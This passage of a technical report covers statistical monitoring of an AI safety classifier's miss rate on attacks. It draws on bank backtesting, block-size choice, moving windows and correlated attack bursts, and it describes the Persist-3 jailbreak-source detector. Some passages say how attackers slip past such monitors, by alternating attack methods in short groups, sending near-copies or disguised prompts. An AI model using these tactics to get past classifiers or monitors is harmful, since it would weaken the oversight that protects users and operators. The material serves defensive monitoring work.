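LR = 2 · [ x · ln(x / (n·p0)) + (n − x) · ln((n − x) / (n·(1 − p0))) ]

LR is zero when the observed rate x/n equals the nominal rate, and it grows as x/n moves away from the nominal rate in either direction. In large samples LR follows a known distribution, so a test at the 5% level rejects the nominal rate when LR exceeds 3.84. For a block of 100 with a nominal rate of 5%, LR is 2.8 for nine misses and 4.1 for ten, so the test rejects at ten or more misses.

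It also rejects at zero or one miss, because it treats a rate that is too low as an error. In banking, a low rate may mean that a model is too cautious. An operator of a safety classifier would welcome fewer misses, but a very low count may also mean that the audit has stopped finding them. A separate test for low counts is better, so that they don't trigger the same alarm as high counts.

In small samples, 3.84 is an approximation. In a block of 100, the chance of rejecting a true rate of 5% is 6.5% instead of the nominal 5%. Lopez (1999), in *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models*, therefore simulated the statistic's distribution rather than use the approximation, though the differences were small in samples of 500 days. A block test can use the exact binomial calculation instead.

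Kupiec's test has low power over a single year. According to Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, Kupiec found only a 65% chance of detecting a model whose true exception rate is 3% instead of 1%. With two years of data the chance rises to about 90%, but supervisors wait twice as long for each result. Campbell gives the one-year threshold as eight exceptions, but the binomial distribution gives 65% for a threshold of seven and 50% for eight. The likelihood ratio also first exceeds 3.84 at seven exceptions.

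The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, turned the count into a traffic-light rule. Supervisors count the exceptions in about 250 trading days. Zero to four puts a model in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone (originally yellow), and ten or more in the red zone. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the error probabilities for each possible cut-off, including these three:

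| Cut-off for rejecting a model | Accurate model (1%) rejected | Model with a 2% rate accepted | Model with a 3% rate accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 7 exceptions | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| 10 exceptions | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

The Committee decided against a single threshold because no cut-off keeps both kinds of error low. With a cut-off of five, supervisors would reject more than one in ten accurate models and accept almost half of the models with double the expected exception rate. With a cut-off of ten, they would almost never reject an accurate model, but they would accept 97% of the models with the doubled rate. In the amber zone, a supervisor should encourage the bank to present more information before taking action. The bank's capital requirement also rises with the number of exceptions. Its multiplier is 1.5 in the green zone, 1.7 at five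 exceptions and 2.0 at ten.

The amber zone starts at a lower count than the block test's rule would give. The Committee starts it at five exceptions, the first count for which the chance of that many *or fewer* is at least 95%. An accurate model has five or more exceptions 10.8% of the time, so the block test's rule at a 5% level would give a threshold of six.

The Committee's zone definitions can easily be applied to a classifier. In a block of 100 attacks with a promised miss rate of 5%, the amber zone would begin at 9 misses and the red zone at 15. At the promised rate, 6.3% of blocks would leave the green zone and about one in 7,000 would reach red. If the miss rate doubled, 68% would leave the green zone and 7% would reach red. This suits an operator that can respond in stages, for example by reviewing the missed attacks after an amber result and restricting access after a red one.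 The amber zone detects far more real deterioration than a single threshold of 12, and a false amber result leads only to some extra review.

The supervisors' count differs from the block test in two ways. Supervisors repeat the count every quarter using the latest twelve months, so consecutive samples share nine months of data, whereas blocks don't overlap. Also, a bank gets one outcome every trading day without searching for it, while an operator has to find the misses.

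The Basel Committee introduced the rule in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) and named independence between days as the rule's primary assumption. The Committee acknowledged that the test has low power but preferred a clear, imperfect rule to one based purely on judgement. Later researchers, starting with Christoffersen in 1998, developed tests of the independence assumption.

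A model can pass such a test and still be poor. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) compared three value-at-risk models on US stock-index futures from 2008 to 2022. A related calibration test rejected all but the simplest, which took its forecast from the previous 250 trading days. That model had the worst forecasting score because it responded slowly to changing conditions. The block test is similarly limited because it gives every miss the same weight, so a classifier can meet its promised miss rate while missing the most dangerous attacks.

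### When the nominal rate is an estimate

So far the 5% has been a fixed number. That is right if the developer promised a 5% miss rate, because the test then checks whether the classifier meets it, however the developer chose it. But an operator may instead want to know whether the classifier has become worse since release. That requires a comparison with the true miss rate at release, which nobody knows exactly.

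Suppose a developer tested 100 attacks before release and the classifier missed five. The true miss rate may have been 8%, since a classifier with that rate misses five or fewer out of 100 about 18% of the time. With a threshold of 12, each later block of 100 would then have a 10% chance of raising an alarm although nothing had changed, instead of the intended 0.4%. The error affects every block because the operator compares them all with the same 5% estimate.

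Fisher's exact test accounts for this uncertainty by comparing the block directly with the release test. If the block contains 16 misses, the two samples together have 21 misses in 200 cases. If the miss rate hasn't changed, every set of 21 cases is equally likely to be the misses, and the chance that 16 or more of them fall in the block is 0.96%. For 15 misses, the chance is 1.6%. At a level of 1%, the threshold therefore rises from 12 to 16.

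| Attacks tested before release | Misses | Alarm threshold in a block of 100 | Power if the rate is now 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 16 | 4% |
| 200 | 10 | 14 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 12 | 30% |

With 1,000 attacks in the release test, the threshold is the same as for a known miss rate of 5%. With 100, the block test has almost no chance of detecting a doubling of the miss rate. Spending months collecting cases in deployment after a release test this small would be a mistake, because the release estimate they are compared with is too imprecise.

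A simpler method is to use the upper confidence bound from the release test as the nominal rate. Five misses in 100 attacks give a 90% upper bound of 9.1%, which leads to a threshold of 17. This protects against false alarms, but a classifier whose true miss rate was 5% could nearly double that rate before exceeding the promised 9.1%. A developer who wants to promise 5% needs a better test result, such as the 3 misses in 149 attacks (2%) that Jawad and colleagues would accept. If the classifier's true rate is also 2%, that rate could more than double without giving the operator reason for an alarm.

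Promising the observed rate with no margin is worse. Zhou and Wang tested this in simulations with 200 labelled cases, choosing settings that kept the observed error rate within 5%. The true error rate was above 5% in 49% to 73% of the trials. An operator monitoring such a system might get an alarm in the first block. The alarm would be correct, but looking for a recent change would waste time because the true error rate was above the promised rate from the start.

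The number of attacks needed before release depends on the margin between the classifier's true miss rate and the promised limit. Priye and colleagues calculate that a system with a true error rate of 5% needs 179 cases for an 80% chance of being certified below 10%, with a 5% chance of error. A narrower margin requires many more cases. When they certify fifty groups at once, each group needs 450 cases if its true error rate is 5% but 13,407 if it is 9%.

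Testing more attacks doesn't help if they differ from those in deployment. In one simulation, Zhou and Wang set a 10% error limit using three groups of data and applied it to three other groups. Under the Clopper–Pearson method, the limit should fail in at most 10% of trials, but it failed in 27%. When they mixed all six groups in both samples, the limit never failed. In their image experiment, fakes made up at most 2% of the accepted pictures for some image generators and 23% to 30% for others at the same setting. A classifier's miss rate may vary just as much between kinds of attack.

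## How block size changes power, false alarms and delay

If the miss rate doubles from 5% to 10%, a block of 200 has a 63% chance of detecting the change and a block of 50 has only a 12% chance. But four blocks of 50 cover the same 200 cases in the same time. If the miss rate stays at 10%, the chance that at least one of the four raises an alarm is 1 − 0.878⁴, or 41%, which is still lower than the large block's 63%. The large block also raises fewer false alarms. At a true miss rate of 5%, the chance of a false alarm is 0.6% for the large block and 1.3% for the four small blocks together.

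The small blocks do worse because the count restarts from zero in each one. Suppose four consecutive small blocks contain 5, 6, 5 and 6 misses. None reaches the threshold of 8, but the total of 22 exceeds the threshold of 19 for a block of 200.

### Short rises

A short rise reverses the result. Suppose that a new trick works for an afternoon, so the classifier misses each of 25 consecutive cases with a probability of 30%, and that the miss rate is 5% before and after. If all 25 cases fall within one block, the exact chances of an alarm in that block are as follows:

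| Block size | Alarm threshold | Lasting rise to 10%: chance of an alarm within 200 cases | 25 cases at 30%: chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 41% | 68% |
| 100 | 12 | 51% | 45% |
| 200 | 19 | 63% | 26% |

A block of 50 has an average count of 8.75 with the short rise, just above its threshold. A block of 200 has an average of 16.25, which is below its threshold because the other 175 cases dilute the rise.

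A signal-to-noise ratio explains both columns. If a rise covers b of the n cases in a block, it adds b(p1 − p0) misses on average. At the nominal rate, the count varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(n p0(1 − p0)). The ratio of the two is

b(p1 − p0) / √(n p0(1 − p0))

When the rise outlasts the block, b equals n and the ratio simplifies to √n (p1 − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)). The ratio then grows with the square root of the block size, so increasing the block from 50 to 200 cases doubles it from 1.6 to 3.2. When the rise is shorter than the block, b stays fixed as n grows, and the ratio shrinks with the square root of the block size. For the 25 cases in the example, it falls from 4.1 in a block of 50 to 2.0 in a block of 200. The ratio is highest when the block is exactly as long as the rise, but operators can rarely know that length in advance.

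Astronomers have the same difficulty with gamma-ray bursts, flashes of light from distant exploding stars that last from a fraction of a second to a few minutes. Ward, Dilillo and colleagues (2022), in *Poisson-FOCuS*, show two recorded bursts. The short, intense one stands out when they count photons in 0.2-second intervals but disappears in 2-second intervals. The fainter one, which lasts about ten seconds, is visible only in the longer intervals. Engineers who look for temporary changes in signals report similar results. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) notes that a test on a window of recent data seems sensitive to any mismatch between the window's length and the change's duration. *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection* (2017) recommends a window of m observations for a change that lasts m observations. The argument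 is partly intuitive. The best test for a change that lasts one observation uses only that observation, and the best test for a permanent change uses the whole past, so a test for anything in between should use about as many observations as the change lasts.

### False alarms over many blocks

The 1% level limits the chance of a false alarm in one block, but an operator tests block after block. If each block has a false-alarm probability α and the cases are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in m blocks is

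1 − (1 − α)^m

An operator can split 10,000 cases into 200 blocks of 50, 100 blocks of 100 or 50 blocks of 200. At a true miss rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm across all the blocks is 47% with blocks of 50, 35% with blocks of 100 and 25% with blocks of 200. Blocks of 50 have the lowest false-alarm probability per block, 0.3%, but the most false alarms overall because there are more of them.

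A fair comparison of block sizes must therefore hold the number of false alarms per case constant. The average number of cases between false alarms is n/α, or about 15,700 for blocks of 50, 23,400 for blocks of 100 and 34,300 for blocks of 200. Medical statisticians compare tests this way. In *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data*, Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017) studied four kinds of chart that hospitals use to notice a rise in deaths or complications. They adjusted each chart to give about one false alarm per 10,000 patients before comparing how fast the charts detected a real change.

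They also show results without the adjustment for one of the charts, which tests patients in equal groups, much like a block test. Its limit is three standard deviations above the expected rate, with extra rules for runs of high results. At a normal complication rate of 10%, groups of 30 patients gave a false alarm every 2,190 patients on average and detected a doubling after 120. Groups of 200 gave one every 29,000 and detected the doubling after 400. The groups of 30 detected the change about three times as fast, so an operator who looked only at detection would choose them and get thirteen times as many false alarms.

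Small blocks can produce alarms that don't matter, even when the test is calculated correctly. *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter in Google's handbook on keeping online services running, considers a service with a target of answering 99.9% of requests correctly over 30 days. A rule that compares the error rate in each ten-minute period with the allowed 0.1% could send up to 144 alerts a day, every day, while the service still meets its target.

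For a block test, the average number of cases between false alarms fully describes the false-alarm risk, because every block starts from zero and has the same false-alarm probability. Tests that carry information forward can concentrate their false alarms in some periods. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) compares several ways to limit false alarms in such tests. The strictest limits the chance of a false alarm within any short stretch, given no earlier false alarm.

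### How long an alarm takes

Raising each threshold by one miss, to 9, 13 and 20, gives the three block sizes nearly equal false alarm rates, so their detection delays can be compared fairly. False alarms are then an average of 66,000 cases apart for blocks of 50, 68,000 for blocks of 100 and 75,000 for blocks of 200.

If the rise begins with the first case of a block and the power of each block is π, the average number of blocks until an alarm is 1/π, so the average delay is

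n / π

With a block of 200 cases and a threshold of 20, the power to detect a doubling of the miss rate is 53.4%, so the average delay is 200/0.534, or about 374 cases.

Usually the rise begins somewhere inside a block. Suppose j cases of the block came before it. The operator has to wait for the remaining n − j cases, and this mixed block raises an alarm with some probability g, which is smaller when j is larger. If it raises none, the next block starts with the miss rate already high, and the wait from there averages n/π. The expected delay is then

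(n − j) + (1 − g) · n / π

Averaging over all starting points gives these delays in cases:

| Block size | Alarm threshold | Rise to 10% | Rise to 20% | Rise to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 | 870 | 80 | 50 |
| 100 | 13 | 530 | 100 | 80 |
| 200 | 20 | 410 | 170 | 140 |

At 100 confirmed cases a week, blocks of 200 detect a doubling of the miss rate in about four weeks and blocks of 50 in nearly nine, but blocks of 50 detect a quadrupling twice as fast as blocks of 200. For moderate rises, small blocks therefore have low power and are slow to detect the change, although they give results more often. Neuburger and colleagues found a small difference of this kind in the records of a hospital that performed about 30 bowel cancer operations a month. A chart with monthly groups signalled a rise in deaths in month 13, whereas quarterly groups would have signalled by month 12.

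The operator can reduce these delays by raising the alarm as soon as the count reaches the threshold, without waiting for the block to fill. As with late labels, the count can't fall again, so the false-alarm probability and power stay the same. This helps most when the miss rate rises steeply. If it jumps to 30% at the start of a block of 200, the count reaches the threshold of 20 after 67 cases on average, 133 cases before the block ends. If the miss rate doubles, raising the alarm early shortens the 374-case delay by only about 30 cases, because nearly half the blocks end without an alarm and the operator has to wait for the next one. Blocks of 50 still detect the jump to 30% sooner, after about 30 cases.

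If the operator has a deadline, such as the one-month limit in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the chance of an alarm before the deadline may be a more useful measure than the average delay. At 100 cases a week, four weeks bring 400 cases. If the miss rate doubles at the start of a block, the chance of an alarm within those 400 cases is 38% with blocks of 50, 59% with blocks of 100 and 78% with blocks of 200. But if the rise begins in the middle of a block of 200, only one full block at the higher rate ends before the deadline, and the chance falls to 59%.

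Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, look for the test most likely to raise an alarm within a set time after a change, among all tests with the same average interval between false alarms. The best test uses only a window of recent data, as a block test does, but it adds up the evidence for every possible starting point of the change within that window. A block test effectively considers only one starting point, the beginning of the block.

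### Rises that cross a boundary

The figures for short rises assumed that all 25 affected cases fell within one block. With blocks of 50, nearly half of the possible starting points for a rise would split these cases between two blocks. At a threshold of 9, a block that contains all 25 raises an alarm 53% of the time. If the cases are split 12 and 13, the chance that either block raises an alarm is only 17%, so an operator could miss the rise just because of where a new block started.

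Public health agencies face this problem when they count disease reports by calendar week. Wallenstein and Naus, in *Scan Statistics for Temporal Surveillance for Biologic Terrorism*, point out that a seven-day cluster of cases is equally worrying if it covers parts of two calendar weeks. They recommend a moving window, which is a continuously updated count of events in the last seven days. For a classifier, the equivalent is a count of misses among the latest 50 cases, updated after each new case, so successive windows share 49 cases. Statisticians call the largest count in any such window a scan statistic. *Detecting Flood‐Rich and Flood‐Poor Periods in Annual Peak Discharges Across Europe* uses the same statistic to test whether years with large floods cluster together more than chance would explain.

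Overlapping windows give chance more opportunities to produce a high count, so they need a higher threshold. Wallenstein and Naus give an approximation for the probability that some window of length w within a period T contains k or more events:

(T/w) · (k − λ) · p(k) + s(k)

where λ is the expected number of events in a window, p(k) is the probability of exactly k events in one fixed window, and s(k) is the probability of more than k. They calculate p(k) and s(k) from the Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur at random times. The binomial distribution suits a window with a fixed number of cases. With 50 cases and 2.5 expected misses, a threshold of 8 would give a false alarm about every 3,700 cases, four times as often as separate blocks with the same threshold. A threshold of 10 reduces this to about one every 50,000.

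At that threshold, the moving window has at least a 37% chance of detecting the short rise wherever it begins, because some window always contains all 25 cases. The true chance is higher, since several windows contain the whole rise and any of them may reach the threshold. Separate blocks with a slightly lower false-alarm rate have a 53% chance of detecting the rise if it fits within one block and a 17% chance if a boundary splits it in half.

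Wallenstein and Naus tested their method on weekly US reports of brucellosis, a bacterial infection, from 2002. Three consecutive weeks had 5, 5 and 9 reports, a total of 19 when about 5 were expected. The formula gave a probability of 0.0004 that so large an excess would occur at some point in a year. They acknowledge that an excess this large needed no formal test.

*Should Observations be Grouped for Effective Monitoring of Multivariate Process Variability?* (2019) compared overlapping and separate groups in simulations of industrial quality control. Overlapping groups detected moderate and large changes sooner at every group size tested. These were changes in variability rather than in a failure rate, so the study supports overlapping groups in general but doesn't show how much sooner they would detect a change in a classifier's miss rate.

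A moving window still has a fixed length, and the best length again depends on the size of the rise. Rafajłowicz and Steland (2008), in *A Binary Control Chart to Detect Small Jumps*, simulated a moving count of yes-or-no outcomes and adjusted its limits to give a false alarm about every 435 observations. Among the window lengths they tried, the best was 71 for a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in the underlying measurement, 28 for half a standard deviation and 23 for three quarters. For a full standard deviation, they expected the best window to be shorter than 12, but windows that short couldn't reach the required interval between false alarms. Small blocks have the same limitation because misses are counted in whole numbers.

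Separate blocks have practical advantages despite their weakness at boundaries. If the cases are independent, so are the block results, and the false-alarm formula is exact. One unusual group of cases can affect only one or two counts. In a moving window, each miss stays in the count until 50 newer cases have arrived, so an alarm may continue long after the problem has ended. In an extreme example from Google's handbook, an alert with a 36-hour window continues for 36 hours after a complete but brief outage.

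### Several block sizes together

An operator who doesn't know how long a rise in the miss rate will last can run tests with more than one block size on the same cases. The operator can divide the acceptable error rate among the block sizes, as Jawad and colleagues did among their candidate guardrails, which gives each test a stricter threshold than it would have alone. The combined false-alarm rate can't exceed the sum of the separate rates, even though the tests share their cases.

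In the running example, the operator can correct for adding blocks of 50 by raising the threshold for blocks of 200 by only one miss, from 19 to 20. Blocks of 200 alone, with the original threshold of 19, give a false alarm every 34,300 cases. With a threshold of 20, they give one every 75,000 cases, and blocks of 50 with a threshold of 9 give one every 66,000. Together, the two tests give at most one every 35,000 cases, almost the same rate as the original test.

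| | Blocks of 200 alone, threshold 19 | Blocks of 50 and 200, thresholds 9 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of cases between false alarms | 34,300 | at least 35,000 |
| Chance of detecting a doubling within 200 cases | 63% | at least 53% |
| Chance of detecting 25 cases at 30% within one small block | 26% | at least 53% |

The operator loses at most ten percentage points of power against a lasting doubling, and doubles the chance of detecting the short rise when the rise fits within a small block. This seems a good trade unless the operator is confident that short rises don't matter.

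Adding many more block sizes brings smaller gains. *A multiple filter test for the detection of rate changes* (2013) describes a simulated series with three changes. Windows of length 10, 25 and 150 together detected all three, but no single window did. However, each additional window raised the threshold that all the windows shared, and according to the study, using too many can reduce the power of the whole test.

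Gaps between block sizes also reduce power. Satellites that search for gamma-ray bursts typically use windows that double in length (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). Ward and colleagues show that a burst whose length falls between two of these can stay below the threshold even though a window of the right length would have detected it. The range of lengths matters more than the number of rules. In the first four years of the Fermi satellite's burst monitor, 135 of its 953 detections came from window lengths that an earlier satellite's software did not include, mostly longer ones.

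Google's recommended alerts combine several time windows and measure failures as a share of an error budget, the number of errors a service may make in 30 days without missing its reliability target. An engineer gets an urgent page if the service uses 2% of the budget in one hour or 5% in six hours, and a ticket for the next working day if it uses 10% in three days. A classifier's operator could likewise treat an alarm from a small block as urgent, because only a steep rise in the miss rate is likely to cause one, and investigate an alarm from a large block more slowly. This arrangement works poorly when there are few attacks. Google notes that at ten requests an hour, a single failure makes the hourly error rate 10% and would page an engineer immediately. One of its remedies is to pool related services. Pooling cases from several classifiers would fill blocks faster but could hide a failure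 in one of them.

### Persist-3: a short window for new kinds of jailbreak

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the drawback of a monitor with a short memory. Its detector, Persist-3, tests whether a stream of attack prompts comes from a source the developer has seen before, where a source is an attack method used against a particular model. Persist-3 compares the model's internal response to each prompt with stored examples from every known source. For each source, it calculates a p-value, roughly the share of stored examples that look at least as unusual for that source as the new prompt does. A low p-value is evidence that the prompt did not come from that source.

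The detector then works in three steps:

1. For each known source, it averages the negative logarithm of the p-values over the latest 10 prompts, so that stronger evidence against the source gives a higher average.
2. It takes the lowest of these averages, which belongs to the source that best explains the recent prompts.
3. It raises an alarm if this lowest average stays at or above a threshold for three consecutive prompts.

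Three overlapping windows of 10 cover 12 prompts, so nothing older than that can affect the decision. This limited memory gives a bound on the delay. Let q be an upper limit, below 1, on the chance that the detector raises no alarm on 12 consecutive prompts from a new source. If the attacks continue, the chance that m separate groups of 12 all pass without an alarm is at most q^m, and adding up these probabilities gives an average delay of at most

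12 / (1 − q)

If q is 0.5, the bound is 24 prompts. The formula has the same form as n/π for a block test, with 12 as the block size and 1 − q as the lowest possible power. The bound doesn't help with a new source that closely resembles a known one, because q then has no useful value below 1. In the experiments, a source's distance from the nearest known source predicted how often Persist-3 detected it, with a correlation of 0.98 across eleven attack methods.

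Qian and colleagues compared Persist-3 with SR-DKW, a detector that accumulates evidence over the whole stream, on streams of 1,000 prompts that switched from a known source to an unseen one halfway through. They set both thresholds using only known sources, under the same limits on false alarms. Persist-3 detected the new source in 45.8% of streams and SR-DKW in 64.8%. The two detectors also combine the sources differently, so the longer history may not explain the whole gap. But when they restricted SR-DKW to the latest 10 prompts, its detection rate fell to 37.7%, which is strong evidence that a longer history helps detect a lasting change.

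The longer history leads to more false alarms on long streams. In a follow-up experiment, Qian and colleagues kept each threshold fixed and lengthened streams that came from a single known source. At 40 prompts, Persist-3 raised a false alarm in 0.05% of streams and SR-DKW in none. At 1,000 prompts, Persist-3 raised one in 1% of streams and SR-DKW in 15%. The main comparison avoids this problem because its thresholds were set on full-length streams.

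The test of shorter windows is harder to interpret because part of their higher detection rate probably comes from extra false alarms. On streams with 40 prompts from each source, windows of 5 detected 57% of the new sources and windows of 10 detected 47%. But windows of 5 also raised false alarms in 1.9% of the single-source streams, while windows of 10 raised none.

Persist-3 raises an alarm only after three consecutive high results. Chance tends to produce isolated high results, so the threshold can be lower. However, this rule makes alarms easier to avoid for attackers who alternate between methods. When groups of 12 prompts from a new source alternated with equally long groups from a known one, Persist-3 raised an alarm in 45% of the new groups. With groups of three prompts, this fell to 8%, although 61% of the streams still produced at least one alarm during a new group. For online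 services, Google advises against a similar rule that triggers an alert only if errors stay high for a set time. In its example, a service that fails completely for five minutes out of every ten never triggers the alert.

Like Leong's monitor, Persist-3 needs no confirmed labels but does not count misses. It tests only for new sources. If a faulty update makes the classifier miss more attacks of a familiar kind, the extra misses won't trigger an alarm because the prompts haven't changed.

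## What bursts of attacks do to the counts

A block of 200 cases has a 0.6% chance of a false alarm if the miss rate is 5% and the cases are independent. Bursts of attacks can make the cases dependent without changing the average miss rate, and this dependence can make a false alarm ten or more times as likely. The effect on the test depends on the kind of burst.

### Three kinds of burst

The simplest kind of burst is a surge, in which more attacks arrive per hour but the classifier still misses each one with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. Blocks of cases fill faster, but each block still has a 0.6% chance of raising a false alarm. If confirmed cases go from 100 to 1,000 a week, false alarms come every 34 weeks on average instead of every 343, but the number of false alarms per case stays the same.

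A burst may also consist of near-copies. Suppose an attacker sends the same prompt 20 times with trivial changes, and the classifier gives all 20 the same verdict. It has a 5% chance of missing this prompt, as with any other. If it catches the prompt, the copies add no misses to the count, but if it doesn't, they add 20, which is enough to pass the threshold of 19 whatever the other 180 cases add. The chance of an alarm in the block rises to 5.2%, nine times the earlier figure, although each of the 200 cases still has a 5% chance of being a miss and the expected count is still 10.

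A classifier doesn't always give real near-copies the same verdict, which is why rewording helped the imagined attacker in Jawad and colleagues' test. Attackers also choose what to repeat, which can raise the average miss rate too. If an attacker tries 20 wordings, finds the one that works and sends it ten more times, the classifier misses 11 of 30 cases, or 37%, even though it misses only 5% of the wordings.

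A random audit weakens the effect of near-copies because it samples only some of them. If reviewers check 1% of all traffic, a campaign needs about 2,000 copies for 20 to end up in a block.

Finally, a burst may bring attacks of a kind that the classifier misses more often. Sandoval and Topcu simulated ten campaigns against Llama-Guard-3, a widely available safety classifier, each with material from a different category of harm. The miss rate ranged from 10.5% to 40.9% across categories. Such differences harm the block test only when the mix of easy and hard attacks changes from block to block.

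Suppose a classifier misses 4% of ordinary attacks and 20% of attacks that use a certain disguise. Seven blocks in eight contain only ordinary attacks. In the eighth, a burst makes half of the attacks disguised, so the miss rate there is 12%. The long-run average miss rate is 5%, but a block of 200 attacks that contains a burst has an 89% chance of raising an alarm, and about 11% of all blocks raise one. Whether those alarms are false depends on whether the developer promised a 5% miss rate on average or at every moment.

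### How correlation widens the count

Near-copies and changes of mix disturb the test for the same mathematical reason, which is that they make the outcomes of cases in the same block correlated. To see the effect on the count, give each case the value 1 if the classifier missed it and 0 if it caught it. Each value has a variance of p(1 − p). The variance of their sum, the number of misses X, is the sum of these n variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair of different cases. There are n(n − 1) such pairs. If two cases in the same block have a correlation of ρ, each pair has a covariance of ρp(1 − p), so

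Var(X) = n p(1 − p) + n(n − 1) ρ p(1 − p) = n p(1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The part before the square brackets is the binomial variance, and the part inside them is the factor by which correlation multiplies it. When counts vary more between blocks than they would under a binomial distribution, statisticians call this overdispersion.

The formula also works if some pairs are more strongly correlated than others, provided ρ is the average correlation over all pairs. In the example with 20 identical copies, only 380 of the 39,800 ordered pairs in the block are correlated, and the average correlation is just under 0.01. Because a block of 200 contains so many pairs, even this correlation, which would be negligible in most statistical work, multiplies the variance by 2.9 and raises the standard deviation of the count from 3.1 to 5.2.

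The variance is only a rough guide to the chance of an alarm. If a block of 200 consists of 20 campaigns, each with ten identical copies, the variance is ten times the binomial variance. The count of misses then reaches 19 if the classifier misses at least two campaigns, which has a probability of 26%. The model in the next example has a slightly larger variance but a much lower chance of an alarm.

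### A miss rate that varies between blocks

The beta-binomial distribution is the standard model for overdispersed counts of this kind. In this model, each block has a miss rate drawn at random from a beta distribution, which describes proportions between 0 and 1, and the classifier misses each case in the block independently at that rate. The model suits a change of mix that lasts about as long as a block.

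A beta distribution has two parameters, a and b. Bayer, Tondolo and Müller (2018), in *Beta regression control chart for monitoring fractions and proportions*, give its mean and variance:

mean = a / (a + b)

variance = ab / [(a + b)²(a + b + 1)]

If μ is the mean, the variance can also be written as μ(1 − μ)/(a + b + 1). Two cases in the same block have the same miss rate, and this is the only connection between them, so their covariance equals the variance of that rate. Dividing it by μ(1 − μ), the variance of a single case, gives the within-block correlation:

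ρ = 1 / (a + b + 1)

If a = 1 and b = 19, the mean miss rate is 5% and ρ is 1/21, or about 0.048. Most blocks have a miss rate below the mean (the median is 3.6%), but 14% have one above 10%. For a block of 200, the variance factor is 1 + 199/21 = 10.5, so the standard deviation of the count rises from 3.1 to 10.0.

With a = 1, the chance of an alarm has a simple exact form. For 200 cases and a threshold of 19 it is a product of 19 fractions:

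P(19 or more misses) = (182/201) × (183/202) × … × (200/219) = 0.165

Bursts therefore raise the alarm probability from 0.6% to 16.5%, although the average miss rate is still 5%. At 100 confirmed cases a week, the operator would get an alarm about every 12 weeks instead of every six and a half years. Suspiciously low counts also become common. About 9% of blocks contain no misses, compared with one in 28,500 if cases were independent.

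| Block size | Alarm threshold | Variance factor | Alarm probability, independent cases | Alarm probability, rate varies between blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 3.3 | 0.3% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 12 | 5.7 | 0.4% | 11.1% |
| 200 | 19 | 10.5 | 0.6% | 16.5% |

Bursts do more harm in larger blocks because the number of pairs of cases grows faster than the number of cases. This reverses part of the advice for independent cases, where larger blocks could reduce false alarms. Blocks of 200 still raise fewer alarms per case, one every 1,200 cases compared with one every 780 for blocks of 50, but both rates are far too high.

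The values a = 1 and b = 19 are illustrative and make the miss rate vary a lot. Setting a = 5 and b = 95 keeps the mean at 5% but reduces the standard deviation of the block's miss rate from 4.8 to 2.2 percentage points, and the correlation to only 1/101. The chance of an alarm in a block of 200 is still 7.1%, twelve times the figure for independent cases. An operator would have trouble noticing variation this mild in the counts, because they have a standard deviation of 3.1 misses even when cases are independent.

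### Correlation that fades with distance

In the beta-binomial model, the first and last cases of a block are as strongly correlated as two neighbours. That is unrealistic for a campaign that lasts an hour in a block that takes two weeks to fill. A two-state Markov chain is a better model for short runs of related attacks. In this model the chance of a miss depends on the outcome of the previous case:

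P(miss, if the previous case was missed) = p + φ(1 − p)

P(miss, if the previous case was caught) = p(1 − φ)

Here φ is the correlation between neighbouring cases. The long-run miss rate is still p, and the correlation between cases d places apart is φ to the power d, so it soon becomes negligible. In a long block, the variance factor approaches

1 + 2(φ + φ² + φ³ + …) = (1 + φ) / (1 − φ)

Unlike the beta-binomial factor, this one doesn't keep growing with block size, because each case is correlated only with the few around it.

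If neighbouring cases have a correlation of 1/21, as in the beta-binomial example, the Markov factor is only 1.1. The standard deviation of the count in a block of 200 rises from 3.1 to 3.2, and the alarm probability rises from 0.6% to 0.8%. The correlation has little effect here because it fades quickly, but the same correlation ruins the test if it extends across the whole block. An operator who measured only the correlation between consecutive cases could not tell which situation applied.

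Strong correlation between neighbours does matter. With φ = 0.5, the chance of a miss is 52.5% after a miss and 2.5% after a catch, so misses come in runs of about two on average. The variance factor is close to 3 at every block size. The alarm probability is 5.5% in a block of 50 and 7.0% in a block of 200. The 7.0% figure is almost the same as in the mild beta-binomial example, which has nearly the same variance.

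Neither model covers a condition that lasts much longer than a block, such as a technique that stays popular for months. Several consecutive blocks would then have a raised miss rate, and their alarms would come close together. The formula for the chance of at least one false alarm in m blocks doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the blocks are independent.

### How correlation lowers power

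A test that raises so many more alarms detects real deterioration more often only in some cases. Suppose the average miss rate doubles to 10% and the within-block correlation stays at 1/21. With the same thresholds, correlation raises power from 12% to 22% in a block of 50 and from 30% to 35% in a block of 100, but lowers it from 63% to 46% in a block of 200. This happens because correlation spreads the counts out in both directions. In a block of 50, the average of 5 misses is below the threshold of 8, so a wider spread pushes more counts over it. In a block of 200, the average of 20 is above the threshold of 19, so a wider spread puts more counts below it. If the miss rate rises to 20%, a block of 200 almost always raises an alarm when cases are independent, but fails to do so 11% of the time when they are correlated.

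Correlation also makes an alarm weaker evidence that the miss rate has risen. A block of 200 is more than 100 times as likely to raise an alarm at a miss rate of 10% as at 5% if cases are independent, but only 2.8 times as likely if their correlation is 1/21. With that correlation, the operator would need a threshold of at least 46 to keep the probability of an alarm at a 5% miss rate within 1%, and the power to detect a doubling of the miss rate would then be 5.5%. Bayer and colleagues likewise warn that, in charts for proportions generally, getting the dispersion wrong can cause many false alarms or a loss of power.

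The effective sample size shows how little information is left. It is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information about the average miss rate as the correlated ones:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

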